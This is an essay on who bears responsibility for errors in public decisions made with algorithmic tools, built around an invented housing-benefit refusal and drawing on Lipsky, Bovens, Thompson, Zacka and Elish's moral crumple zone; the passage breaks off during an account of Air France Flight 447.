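# Lipsky's discretion argument and responsibility for errors in public automated decisions

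## How a public decision made with an algorithm is produced and signed

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether to grant a benefit, issue a visa or send a social worker to visit a family. Many agencies now do part of this work with a decision tool, which is software that scores, classifies or recommends in an individual case, using either fixed rules or machine learning. The result often goes to a signing official, the worker in whose name the agency formally makes the decision and whose name appears on the letter.

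Other people have shaped the decision before the official opens the file. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat decision-making as a process that begins when an agency commissions a system, continues through building the model and making the decision, and includes any later investigation. They point out that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or in an assumption someone made while designing it. An invented benefits case illustrates the process.

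### One refusal, from statute to signature

Joan Pell cooks in a school kitchen and rents a flat. The school pays her 1,200 a month, but it pays her August money in June as holiday pay, so she receives 2,400 in June and nothing in August. In early July she claims a housing supplement of 300 a month, open to tenants whose "regular income" is below 1,400. She qualifies on any sensible reading of those words. Three weeks later she receives a refusal signed by Martin Dray, a benefits officer.

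The legislature wrote the rule. Its members set the limit at 1,400 and left "regular" undefined because pay takes too many forms for one definition. They can know what the scheme costs and, if someone tells them, that schools pay holiday money in a lump sum. They can also change the rule for everyone. When they voted, they could not have known anything about Pell, because Pell had not yet claimed.

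Two years later a minister told the agency to spend 8 per cent less on the supplement, although the law had not changed. Ministers see monthly totals. The minister could work out that, under a fixed rule, spending usually falls because fewer people claim or because officials refuse more claims, and could have asked which was happening. The minister can withdraw the target or pay for more staff, but does not decide claims.

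The agency responded by buying a tool. Its purchasing team asked for software that would pick out claims likely to fail, and set it to recommend refusal at a score of 70 out of 100. Before the contract was signed, the team could demand almost anything, including a separate test on people with uneven pay and a right to inspect the model. Now the agency has to pay for every change and wait its turn with the supplier. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes procurement as the point where an agency formally hands public authority over to the design of a system. If that is right, the purchasing team had the most power over Pell's claim before Pell made it.

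An engineer at the supplier then had to turn "regular income" into a number. The tax office's data feed returned the latest three months of pay immediately and older months only after a day, so she averaged three months. For Pell the average is (1,200 + 1,200 + 2,400) / 3 = 1,600, which is over the limit. She knows about the three-month window and could change it in an afternoon. In her tests the tool's results matched past decisions in 94 cases out of 100, and there were too few school cooks to lower that figure noticeably. She has never seen a claimant's file, and she does not know how much weight officials will give the score.

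The chain also includes a payroll clerk at the school, who reported Pell's June pay to the tax office as a single sum. Raso and Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy*, describe how digital systems spread decisions across data providers, designers and caseworkers. Staff in one office may spot a mistake in data from another but be unable to correct it.

Dray's manager sets the caseload at 45 files a day, which leaves ten minutes for each file in a working day of seven and a half hours. She can look up how often officers depart from the tool's recommendation, but she cannot change the score. She can slow the work down, but this would lead to a backlog and a missed target.

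Then the file reaches Dray. His screen shows the number 83 and the word "refuse", with no mention of a three-month average. Pell's payslips are in the file, and the one for June has a line reading "holiday pay, August". Dray has the authority to grant the claim. He has ten minutes for the file. Reading the payslips would take four, and calling the school to confirm them would take the other six. He reads the summary page and signs the refusal.

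Nobody in the chain could see the whole error. The engineer who knew about the window had never heard of Pell, and Dray, who had Pell's payslips, didn't know about the window. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a person who oversees a tool needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it. They also need self-control and intentions that fit the role. Their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, and effectiveness is a matter of degree. Dray had causal power, but his epistemic access was poor, partly because he was short of time, which the paper lists among the things that can undermine it.

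### Discretion, accountability, culpability and liability

"Responsible" can mean several things in Pell's case, and four narrower words keep them apart.

Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules permit. The law leaves the meaning of "regular" open, so Dray may set the June payment aside as irregular and grant the claim. He still has this discretion at minute eleven, because the rules still permit both outcomes, but the caseload makes one of them much harder to reach. Anyone who judges an official's discretion by the rules alone will overstate what the official can do with it.

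Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, a body that can ask questions, challenge the answers and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that researchers on algorithms draw widely on this account.

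If Pell appeals to a tribunal, the agency must explain the refusal, and the tribunal can ask why a cook on 1,200 a month counts as earning 1,600 and set the decision aside. The appeal therefore has every part of accountability as Bovens defines it. He requires only that consequences be possible, and they may be informal, such as bad publicity. He words it this way partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but still obtain redress for people.

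Transparency and control don't meet this test, though people often call them accountability. If the supplier published the tool's code, that transparency could help a tribunal, but it wouldn't make anyone answer to anyone else. The minister's savings target is a form of control because it steers Dray's work every day, but it doesn't require anyone to explain themselves to a forum.

An agency also faces many forums. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones, and each applies its own standard. A parliamentary committee may praise the agency for the falling cost of the supplement while a court finds Pell's refusal unlawful.

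The forum also faces the problem of many hands: so many people contributed to the outcome that it is hard to find anyone responsible for it. Bovens describes four ways to deal with this. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body. It can call the person at the top, who answers to the forum for everyone below and deals with subordinates internally. It can pick any member and hold that person to account for the whole, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral judgement except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge individuals by what each of them contributed, which he considers the fairest approach when the forum imposes sanctions. This last approach also takes the most work, because someone has to reconstruct who did what. In government, the person at the top usually answers, so Dray might never appear before an outside forum.

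Culpability means deserving blame for an outcome. Philosophers usually hold that it requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of it, according to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dray did not know that the score rested on three months of pay. Ignorance often excuses, but most philosophers deny that it does when the person is at fault for being ignorant. Dray's ignorance would excuse him much less if the agency had circulated a one-page warning about lump sums and he had deleted it unread. If no such warning existed, he has a better excuse, although the payslip was still in the file.

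The case is harder if Dray learned in training that schools pay holiday money in June but did not think of it that afternoon. Some philosophers hold that a person is directly to blame only if he was consciously aware of doing wrong, so the lapse excuses Dray unless an earlier fault caused it. Others also count what he knew but was not thinking about, so he could still be directly to blame. The signed letter does not help decide between these views, and it does not record whether there was a warning or what Dray remembered.

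Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without culpability. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), in the same encyclopedia, explains the two main forms. Under fault liability, a person must pay for harm caused by taking less care than a reasonable person would, even if that particular person could not have done better. Under strict liability, a person must pay even if they took reasonable care. For example, someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for the injuries the blasting causes, however careful the work. If the law in Pell's country required the agency to repay wrongly refused claimants regardless of how the mistake arose, the agency would owe her 1,500 after five months, even if no one in the chain had done anything wrong.

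With a few more invented facts, discretion, liability, accountability and culpability each fall to a different party. If the law protects individual officers from claims for compensation, Dray has discretion but no liability, and the agency has to pay for his choice. If the minister who set the target resigns, a successor nine days into the job has to face the questions in parliament, and is accountable but not culpable. If the engineer noticed in testing that lump sums distorted the average and kept quiet to meet a delivery date, she is culpable, but no forum can call her because the contract obliges only her employer to answer, and only to the agency. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) identifies this kind of gap, in which accountability suffers because the public can demand answers from the end users of a supplier's software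 but not from others whose responsibilities matter as much.

The new minister's position looks unfair only if answering is a form of punishment. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, separates answering from punishment. In his basic sense, people are responsible if they can explain themselves as rational beings, either with a justification (the act was right) or with an excuse (the act was not right, but they had good reasons for being in the state that led to it). A person can answer fully and bear no blame. Asked why he refused the claim, Dray might first offer a justification, that the claimant's income was over the limit, and then an excuse once someone shows him the payslip.

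### Four arrangements between official and tool

A signature has some practical value whether or not it shows who is responsible for an error. Raso and Adelmant observe that people who want an outside body to review a decision must know whom to name, usually a ministry or a senior official, and that this becomes very hard once many hands produce the decision. A signature at least gives Pell a name to start with. It is less certain that it also identifies a person who controlled the outcome, and Lipsky's 1980 argument about discretion and accountability gives reasons for doubt. Much depends on whether the official can override the tool's result by replacing it with a different one. The official may be free to do so, may have to justify it, or may be unable to do it, or there may be no official at all.

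If Dray is free to ignore the tool, he can grant Pell's claim despite a score of 83 without telling anyone why. His signature on a refusal is most informative under this arrangement, because he could have granted the claim, but the signature doesn't show whether he looked at the payslips.

Dray may instead have to justify an override. He can agree with the screen in one click, but to disagree he must write a reason that his manager will read. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an official who expects to have no good explanation may let a result stand rather than file the report. They also see a case for the duty to justify overrides, because people who feel accountable may pay closer attention. Which effect is stronger in Dray's office probably depends on whether he has time to turn a suspicion about the June figure into a written reason.

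Under another arrangement, Dray cannot override the software at all, just as assessors cannot change the results of Australia's aged-care assessment tool. He enters the facts, the software returns a refusal, and he signs it. A "disagree" button that sent a message to a mailbox nobody reads would not change his position; Sterz and colleagues call such things "pseudo-options". Gardner describes a man who knocks someone over because a third person pushed him. Asked why he did it, the man can only explain that he was not acting, unless he could have done something as he fell, such as shouting a warning. For Dray, the equivalent would be to report the error or refuse to sign.

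Even when Dray cannot override the result, he may keep some discretion over what he enters. Raso and Adelmant note that the software's output depends on how caseworkers describe the facts. If the form lets Dray enter the holiday pay under "other payments" instead of "wages", he can change the result.

Finally, there may be no official handling the case. The software draws on the tax data, calculates 1,600 and sends the refusal overnight, with the name of the agency's director at the bottom. The director has more power over the tool than Dray had, because she can suspend it or order a check on every claimant with a lump sum in June. But she has never opened Pell's file, and if Pell writes to her, she will be hearing of Pell for the first time.

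## Lipsky's argument about discretion and accountability

Long before agencies bought decision tools, officials were signing decisions that other people or lack of time had largely settled. The best-known account of how this happens is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980). Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public workers who deal directly with citizens and have real discretion over what those citizens receive or suffer, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. He argued that these workers' decisions, added together, are the policy that citizens get.

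Martin Dray doesn't fit this group neatly, because he works from a file and never meets Joan Pell, and many of the habits Lipsky describes come from having to manage a person face to face. But most of Lipsky's argument depends only on conditions that Dray does work under. He has an undefined phrase to apply, 45 files to get through, and a manager who can count his decisions far more easily than she can judge them.

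### Judgement, scarcity and routine

Lipsky starts from work that rules cannot fully specify. Some situations, such as a police officer approaching a hostile stranger, are too complicated for written instructions. In others, the public wants an official to notice what is particular about a case, as when a judge fits a sentence to an offender. Adding rules may not help. American welfare departments had such long and frequently changing regulations that staff could reliably follow only the basic ones. Police officers had so many laws to enforce that they had to choose among them.

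Lipsky also thought that machines could not substitute for this kind of judgement. That is less certain now than it was in 1980, because software can learn from past cases without anyone writing out the rule. He also expected the rich to keep paying for human teachers and doctors while the poor got a computer terminal, a worry that does not depend on what machines can do.

Workers must also decide which of several conflicting goals their judgement should serve. Legislators often leave these conflicts unresolved and pass them down to workers. American welfare programmes, for example, were supposed both to support people's incomes and to reduce their dependency. Congress had never chosen between the two goals, so welfare workers had to do so several times a day when deciding doubtful claims.

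Lipsky also points to a shortage of time. He cites a court that dealt with 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less, and legal aid lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but were actively working for about a dozen. He doubts that more staff would solve this, and compares public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew more drivers until the traffic jam came back. A newly hired lawyer would take over some of the neglected clients and then work actively for a dozen of them. More people would get help, but each would get about as much attention as before.

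This is probably too strong as a general law. Pell's housing supplement has a fixed income limit, which limits the number of eligible tenants, so an agency could in principle hire enough officers to read every payslip. Lipsky argues more convincingly that agencies rarely spend new money this way, because they can report a larger number of cases to a legislature but have no comparable figure for how carefully officers handle them.

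Workers therefore ration services by making people wait, asking for more documents or keeping quiet about a benefit. New York City cut its acceptance of new welfare cases by 17 per cent at seven centres by scrutinising applications more closely and requiring more paperwork. Workers also simplify their work by sorting people into types and asking only the questions that fit the type. Lipsky reports a study by Carl Hosticka of two legal aid offices, where lawyers interrupted their clients 10.4 times in an average 35-minute interview and clients interrupted the lawyers 3.8 times. Many clients were trying to tell their story while the lawyer was trying to complete a form. A lawyer who works like this will keep finding that clients have the usual problems, because the lawyer never records the unusual ones.

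### What supervisors can measure

Lipsky argues that supervisors in street-level work cannot meet the conditions for noticing and correcting problems in how workers use their discretion. A supervisor would have to know what she wants workers to do and be able to rank her aims where they conflict. She would have to be able to measure performance and compare one worker with another. Her rewards and penalties would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the other pressures on the worker.

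Accountability is difficult partly because the worker supplies the evidence. Interviews and lessons happen in private, and the worker writes the record afterwards, often sketchily and with later criticism in mind. A record can show that a social worker asked the required questions, but it is much weaker evidence that she acted correctly on the answers.

Supervisors therefore measure what they can count, and workers change their behaviour to suit the measure. The sociologist Peter Blau studied an employment agency that began to judge its counsellors by how many clients they placed in jobs, and the counsellors focused on the people who were easiest to place. Police in Washington, D.C., took pride in a fall in serious crime until a study found that they were recording most burglaries as thefts of goods worth less than fifty dollars, the threshold for a serious offence.

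Lipsky's most useful example for benefit decisions is an audit under the Nixon administration. The federal welfare department checked how often staff accepted people who did not qualify, but not how often they turned away people who did. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an officer decides 100 claims, wrongly granting 5 and wrongly refusing 5. To improve her score, she starts refusing 20 doubtful claims that she would previously have granted, 16 of them from eligible people. Her wrongful grants fall from 5 to 1, so the audit shows a large improvement, but her wrongful refusals rise from 5 to 21 and her total errors from 10 to 22.

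### The Boston housing rule

The book's best illustration of routines turning into policy comes from Boston. In December 1968, under pressure from the federal housing department, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff were to offer each applicant a place only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Anyone who refused those offers went to the bottom of the waiting list. The rule was meant to take the choice of project away from staff.

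Many of the staff disliked the rule because it meant sending people to places where they did not want to live. They worried in particular about the elderly, poor white tenants whom they had traditionally favoured and who filled the better projects. Staff were also swamped with applications, so nobody could check their work closely. The rule allowed exceptions for emergencies, and staff told favoured applicants how to qualify for them while processing everyone else in the ordinary way. Files often went missing, and a clerk could help an applicant by finding theirs. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies, or showed unwelcome applicants only the unattractive or unsafe flats.

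The integration plan failed even though the authority never repealed the rule. A Black family that applied in 1969 would have been subject to the policy clerks and project managers were jointly making, regardless of the rule the authority had adopted. No single clerk could have produced that result, and most of what each one did would have looked like ordinary office work.

### Two conclusions

Lipsky writes that bureaucratic accountability is "virtually impossible to achieve" among lower-level workers with a great deal of discretion, at least for the quality of their work. Supervisors can still find out whether a nurse ran a test or whether Dray cleared his 45 files.

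Lipsky counts people as accountable when they are very likely to respond to legitimate authority. Bovens, who defines accountability as answering to a forum, would call much of this control. Lipsky considers a definition of that kind and rejects it, because a worker can answer to a superior without doing what the superior wants. In Bovens's terms, Lipsky concludes that superiors cannot reliably control the quality of street-level work. This leaves open whether a tribunal could make Dray explain a particular refusal.

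It also depends on how open the question is. Lipsky reasons that an agency cannot hold a worker to a preferred response if it wants the worker to find a fresh response to each person. That is persuasive for teaching a difficult child, but much less so for Pell's case, because she earns 1,200 a month and has payslips to prove it. A reviewer could tell from her file in half an hour that the refusal was wrong. Dray's manager could do the same for a sample of files, so "virtually impossible" overstates the difficulty for this sort of error.

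Lipsky also concludes that the problem of street-level bureaucrats lies more in the structure of their work than in their individual character. He observes that many people enter these jobs wanting to help, and that similar habits then appear in schools, courts and welfare offices. He expects people to behave differently under different conditions. For example, lawyers who took four or five cases at a time would not treat clients the way lawyers with a hundred do.

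The evidence for this is suggestive. Lipsky assembled other people's studies of many occupations, and the similarities between them are hard to attribute to chance. But he did not follow the same workers through a change in workload, which would have separated the effect of the job from that of the people who choose it. He also protects the theory from the most obvious test. If a school cuts its classes from 30 pupils to 25 and nothing improves, he can answer that the benefits may begin only at around 15. He may well be right, but then the failure of a modest reform is not evidence against either him or his critics.

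The two conclusions are independent. A manager might be unable to see the quality of her officials' work even if they were all excellent, and officials with only ten minutes for each file would still make bad decisions even if she could see every decision perfectly.

Later readers have sometimes simplified Lipsky's argument. Nordin (2021), in *Ambiguity and Accountability*, leaves out scarcity, which is central to Lipsky's account, and traces the worker's dilemma to ambiguous laws. These laws force officials to use discretion, and agencies write standard procedures to relieve the strain. Nordin adds that the procedures then become the standard for judging the worker, so an inquiry examines whether an officer followed training and not what happened to the citizen. This addition is closer to Lipsky's book than Nordin allows, since Lipsky had already described head teachers who check whether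 teachers obey the rules because they cannot easily check whether anyone is learning.

### Whether either conclusion excuses the worker

Lipsky does not infer that these workers are blameless from the claim that nobody can hold them to account. In the preface he writes "I do not exonerate street-level bureaucracies", but this refers to the agencies. He makes no general judgment about whether the individuals who work in them are to blame, so a reader who wants to reach one has to add a premise about blame.

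People can plainly be to blame for what their superiors cannot check, so the premise needed for the conclusion about supervision is false. A Boston clerk who left a Black applicant's file in a drawer was no less culpable because his manager would never find out. If anything, the lack of supervision makes the case against him stronger, since nobody was forcing him to do it. The difficulty of checking affects proof but has no bearing on what he deserves. A forum that has only the clerk's own records may be unable to tell a hidden file from a lost one, and it should then be slow to punish him.

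The conclusion about working conditions comes closer to excusing Dray, because culpability normally requires some control. He cannot give every file the attention it needs. If he did not choose which files to neglect and Pell's happened to be one of them, most of the fault lies with whoever set the caseload.

But scarcity explains the amount of neglect in an office much better than it explains who suffers it. Dray has 450 minutes a day. He could spend 20 minutes on each of five puzzling files and still have 8.75 minutes for each of the other forty, so he has some control over where the extra minutes go. He is doing a hard job well if he gives them to files where the payslips and the score seem to disagree, but the caseload does not excuse him if he gives them to claimants whose surnames sound like his own. Similarly, the Boston staff could use overwork as a cover for favouring white tenants,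 but it did not require them to do so.

Officials can also hide a choice from themselves. "Denying discretion is a common way to limit responsibility," Lipsky writes, and he gives "It's the law" as a typical example. He thinks workers say such things partly to deflect claimants and partly because they sincerely believe them, which protects them from seeing their own shortcomings. If Dray is free to override the tool and tells Pell that the computer refused her, he is denying discretion too. He may believe what he says and so not be lying, but the belief is convenient, and he could have tested it by granting a claim.

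Officials could also sign other people's decisions without software. Lipsky describes doctors who informally left dosages to ward attendants, and judges who left sentences to probation officers. He lists "rubber-stamping", or accepting someone else's judgement in place of one's own, among the ways workers save effort. A judge who adopts every recommendation is still answerable for the general decision to do so, even if he knows too little about a given defendant to be blamed for the particular sentence. This also describes Dray well, provided that he could have done otherwise.

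Sometimes a worker needs no excuse, because staying in a bad job was right. Lipsky asks whether teachers and welfare workers should resign from agencies that treat people badly, and notes that their replacements might care less. In Gardner's terms, an officer who stays and rations as fairly as he can may have a justification, not just an excuse.

Nordin would judge officials by the consequences of their decisions, allowing for extenuating circumstances, rather than by whether they followed procedure. Dray could then no longer excuse an error by pointing to a correctly completed form. But this standard also raises Lipsky's problem of how to measure results. A teacher whose pupils do badly may have taught the hardest class in the school. If one of Dray's colleagues makes fewer errors, someone has to check that she had the same caseload and equally awkward files before concluding that Dray should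 have done as well. If she did, her record is strong evidence against him. Lipsky says that some workers under these pressures keep a balanced view of their clients and of what they can do for them, so the pressures do not fully determine how workers behave.

### Objections from later researchers

Tony Evans and John Harris, two British scholars of social work, discussed Lipsky's work in a 2004 article on whether managers had ended professional discretion. They argued that discretion comes in degrees and that researchers have to establish how much exists in each situation. More rules can create more discretion, they argued, because someone has to interpret the rules and choose between them. They also held that discretion is neither good nor bad in itself. It may serve a client, protect an abusive professional, or let politicians shift responsibility to the people who carry out their decisions.

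Much of this is compatible with the book. Lipsky calls discretion a relative concept and says that an officer on traffic duty has little of it. He also describes workers stretching a rule to benefit their patients. Veterans' hospitals in the United States could not treat outpatients unless they were awaiting admission, and doctors seem to have put patients on the admission list so they could treat them. When the system began to allow outpatient care, one hospital enrolled 148 people in the new programme within five months. Its admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from the list to the programme. The doctors' method resembles the one the Boston clerks used, but the two differ morally in who gained and who lost by it.

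Evans and Harris's argument is a stronger objection to a careless use of Lipsky, which assumes that an official has discretion because of his job title. Dray has some discretion over the meaning of "regular" but none over the limit of 1,400. Evans and Harris's remark about politicians also applies here. The minister who asked for 8 per cent less spending never told anyone to refuse a school cook, and can truthfully say that officers decide each claim on its merits. Lipsky was similarly suspicious of reforms that were supposed to remove discretion, and asked whether one of them had just transferred it to other employees. Those employees would now include the people who design decision tools.

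Peter Hupe and Michael Hill object to treating accountability as running only from worker to superior. In *Street-level bureaucracy and public accountability* (2007), they place the worker in a small network of relations within a policy system of nested decisions. Workers answer to their agency, fellow professionals and citizens, each of whom may want a different kind of explanation. A failure of control from above therefore doesn't show that accountability has failed altogether.

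This seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the phrase "virtually impossible". Lipsky wrote that workers owe the client an appropriate response as well as owing the agency obedience, but he doubted that anyone except a superior could enforce this duty to clients. In his view, professionals dislike criticising one another, and clients seldom know how the agency treated anyone else. His pessimism may be excessive where different people have different parts of the evidence. Pell knows why June was unusual, another officer knows what a careful person can do in ten minutes, and Dray's manager knows how often he overrides the tool. A forum that heard all three might judge the refusal well, though none of them could do so alone. Lipsky's own proposals go some way towards this. He wanted agencies to give clients written summaries of what had happened in their case and to review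 routinely whether people were getting everything they were entitled to.

Another objection is that Lipsky leaves too little room for conscience. For their 2003 book *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected work stories from police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors. The workers talked about particular people and what those people deserved, and seldom presented themselves as agents of the state applying or bending its rules. Some described making their own work harder, or even more dangerous, to help someone they thought worthy. Lipsky's theory, in which workers mainly try to get through the day, does not obviously predict this behaviour.

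Lipsky has a reply, though it makes the stories less flattering to the workers. He expected workers to make an exceptional effort for a few clients because it lets them keep believing that they are good at a job they cannot do properly for everyone. The teacher's pet, he says, confirms the teacher's own ability. People also choose which stories to tell a researcher, and they probably tell more about the family they rescued than about the many they hurried through. The two accounts differ on what would happen if the caseload fell sharply. Much of the favouritism should fade if it is mostly a way of coping, but it should survive if it comes from the worker's convictions about who deserves help. In the second case, the worker would be more open to both blame and credit for it.

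The political theorist Bernardo Zacka combines parts of both views. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) argues that public agencies rely on front-line staff to be sensible moral agents who interpret vague instructions and weigh competing values, but that the daily conditions of the work wear down their capacity to do so. He spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, and his first day there illustrates the problem.

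At the start of the season for help with heating bills, the office stopped seeing people without appointments one morning, and Zacka had to turn them away. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka felt some sympathy and thought of dropping everything else to help, but he also felt an urge to put the man in his place. He stared blankly, said that he was just doing his job, and moved on, telling himself that there was nothing else he could have done. Early that afternoon, a case manager whose client had not turned up told him to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to be seen. He now had the power to decide who was let in, and he noticed that he could hide it by saying again that he was just doing his job.

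"Just doing my job" described Zacka's powers fairly accurately in the morning, but by mid-afternoon it would have been an evasion. A claimant at the desk could not have told the difference, and Pell has the same difficulty with Dray's signature.

Zacka's three impulses reappear in the book as settled types: the caregiver, the enforcer and the indifferent official. Each attends to one thing the job requires, whether concern for the person, protection of the rules or getting through the queue, and neglects the rest. Eight months in one office cannot establish how common these types are, but they explain more exactly than Lipsky does how a decent person comes to do the job badly. They also complicate the question of blame, because the failure builds up over years. Suppose that Dray has handled 45 files a day for a decade and no longer sees anything odd in a line reading "holiday pay, August".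 He may not have been able to notice it on the afternoon he refused Pell. Whether that excuses him depends on what the agency did to him over those ten years and what he did to resist it. Zacka thinks that workers can resist, partly through their own daily discipline and partly through colleagues who hold one another to account when the rules don't settle a case. Some of Dray's failure to notice is his own fault if he had such colleagues and stopped listening to them, but much less of it is if the agency put him in a room by himself with a screen and a quota.

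## Theories of responsibility when many people and a tool share a decision

The workers Lipsky described made policy through thousands of separate judgements. The engineer who chose a three-month average of income made one, and the software repeats it in every claim for the housing supplement, including Joan Pell's. Lipsky's argument applies to her case only if it covers the people who now make the choices, and researchers disagree about who those people are.

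### From the desk to the design office

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that street-level bureaucrats had vanished from some large agencies and that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) restated the argument with new Dutch examples and described agencies passing through three forms.

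In a street-level bureaucracy, an official weighs each case and often knows the applicant. Until the 1980s, Dutch officials in many fields had few detailed rules and followed office custom where rules were missing. Female students received a smaller study grant because officials assumed women could sew their own clothes.

In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types the facts into a system and checks the decision it produces. Any discretion she has left lies in how she reads the form and what she enters. Martin Dray works in roughly this kind of office.

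In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the ordinary cases without an official. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose software prepares a claim for child benefit that the parents only have to check. In 2014 the software decided 77 per cent of these claims. Civil servants decided the rest, mostly cases of possible fraud and cases with a foreign element.

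Someone still has to choose what counts as income, which databases to trust and which cases a person should see. Zouridis and colleagues therefore call the system builders "the new street-level bureaucrats, although they never see an individual case". At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes system improvements to management. They have no formal decision-making power, but in practice they steer much of the software's development. Dray is in the opposite position, since the law gives him discretion that his caseload makes hard to use.

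The paper's claim covers only agencies that mass-produce decisions, such as tax and benefit offices, and not police, schools or courts. The paper also credits automation with removing the prejudices of individual officials, which is fair if one officer dislikes a claimant's surname. But the whole office followed the custom about women students, and an engineer could have programmed it into the system.

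### Whether discretion moved or spread

Other researchers doubt that discretion simply moved. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose 2007 study of Dutch agencies Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that officials kept room to interpret and choose, and that the technology concealed this. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, add, citing the same study, that the system recorded what officials decided but not how much discretion they had used. A log of Dray's refusals would likewise show 45 decisions a day but not which ones he had thought about.

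Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a tool called SALER warns of financial irregularities in public contracts. Inspectors treat an alert as a starting point, may override it, and tell the technical staff how to improve the risk indicators. In two Swedish municipalities, social assistance caseworkers help adjust the automated rules when the software misclassifies applications. Discretion in these places moves both ways between designers and users, because the users also help design the tool. Goldsmith and Yang chose their cases to illustrate a concept, so the cases cannot show how common such arrangements are. The Spanish inspectors also reported that the model's logic was hard to interpret and that they were unsure who was responsible.

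The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one person can gain discretion without another losing it. The engineer has power over the rule. If she averaged income over twelve months instead of three, Pell's would come out at 1,200 and Pell would qualify, as would every other school cook on the same pay. Dray has power only over Pell's file. Bovens and Zouridis are right that the engineer's kind of power has grown enormously, but it doesn't follow that Dray's kind has disappeared.

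This change affects Lipsky's two conclusions differently. He doubted that supervisors could see the quality of street-level work, partly because much of it happens in private. A three-month window is written down, and a reviewer could test it on a thousand old files in a day. Designers should therefore be easier to supervise than teachers, though in practice they may not be. In the Dutch tax and child benefit systems, the decision rules were virtually untraceable, and even the IT experts could not separate them from years of accumulated software. Although an agency can't put a supervisor in every classroom, it can fix this problem by keeping better records.

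Lipsky also concluded that working conditions explain officials' behavior better than character does, and this applies almost unchanged to the engineers who build automated systems. An engineer with a deadline also has to ration her attention, and she will test the common kinds of pay before the rare ones. Her mistakes spread further than a clerk's, though. Dutch agencies pass their results to one another, so an error about income at one agency can decide a claim at another. Some of their systems cannot delete a wrong entry and can only attach a note to it.

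### Thompson's two criteria

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article, Dennis Thompson discussed the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of deciding whom to hold responsible when many people have shaped a decision. He argued that holding the person at the top or the whole group responsible distorts the idea of responsibility. In Pell's case, a minister would be blamed for an average she had never heard of if responsibility went to the top. Blaming the whole group would treat an engineer who hid a fault the same as a colleague who reported it.

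Thompson preferred personal responsibility, which depends on two criteria. A person meets the causal criterion if what they did, or failed to do, contributed to the outcome. They meet the volitional criterion if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Several people pass the causal test in Pell's case. She would have received the supplement if the engineer had used a longer window, if the purchasing team had tested the tool on uneven pay, if the payroll clerk had reported the holiday money separately, or if Dray had read the payslips and acted on them. Any one of these would have been enough. Each person's responsibility therefore doesn't shrink because others could also have prevented the refusal, just as a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is no less responsible because three other lifeguards ignored the swimmer too.

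The volitional test separates them. The payroll clerk had no reason to think that anyone would average the June figure, so her ignorance excuses her. The engineer knew about the window and could have asked how schools pay their staff. Dray was under pressure but was not compelled, and he had time to read the payslips, though not to do much else. He might add that any of his colleagues would have signed the same refusal. This is a poor excuse, because it would excuse all of them equally, but if it is true, replacing Dray will not prevent the next such mistake.

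The criteria give a less satisfying answer when everyone's ignorance is honest. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, explain how a tool can produce this situation. An official who relies on a system for all the relevant knowledge has no independent reason to overrule it, and so cannot justify departing from it when making a decision. They conclude that officials should find out whether a system is acceptable before relying on it, and put more effort into this when an error would do more harm. They also conclude that designers should build systems that allow users to meet their obligations.

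Dray is not quite in this position, because the payslip marked "holiday pay, August" gave him a reason independent of the tool. If the agency had removed payslips from the file to save time, the volitional criterion would excuse him almost completely, and attention would turn to whoever had removed them. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) likewise came to treat the problem of many hands in complex organisations as a matter of design.

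### Flight 447 and the moral crumple zone

People do not always assign blame by Thompson's criteria. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

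One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that measurement, so control passed to the pilots, and the aircraft's computers stopped protecting them against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. One of the junior pilots pulled back on his stick and raised the nose, although a pilot recovers from a stall by lowering it.

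His colleague tried to take over, but neither man could feel through his stick what the other was doing. The angle of the wings to the air reached 41 degrees, so far outside the normal range that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

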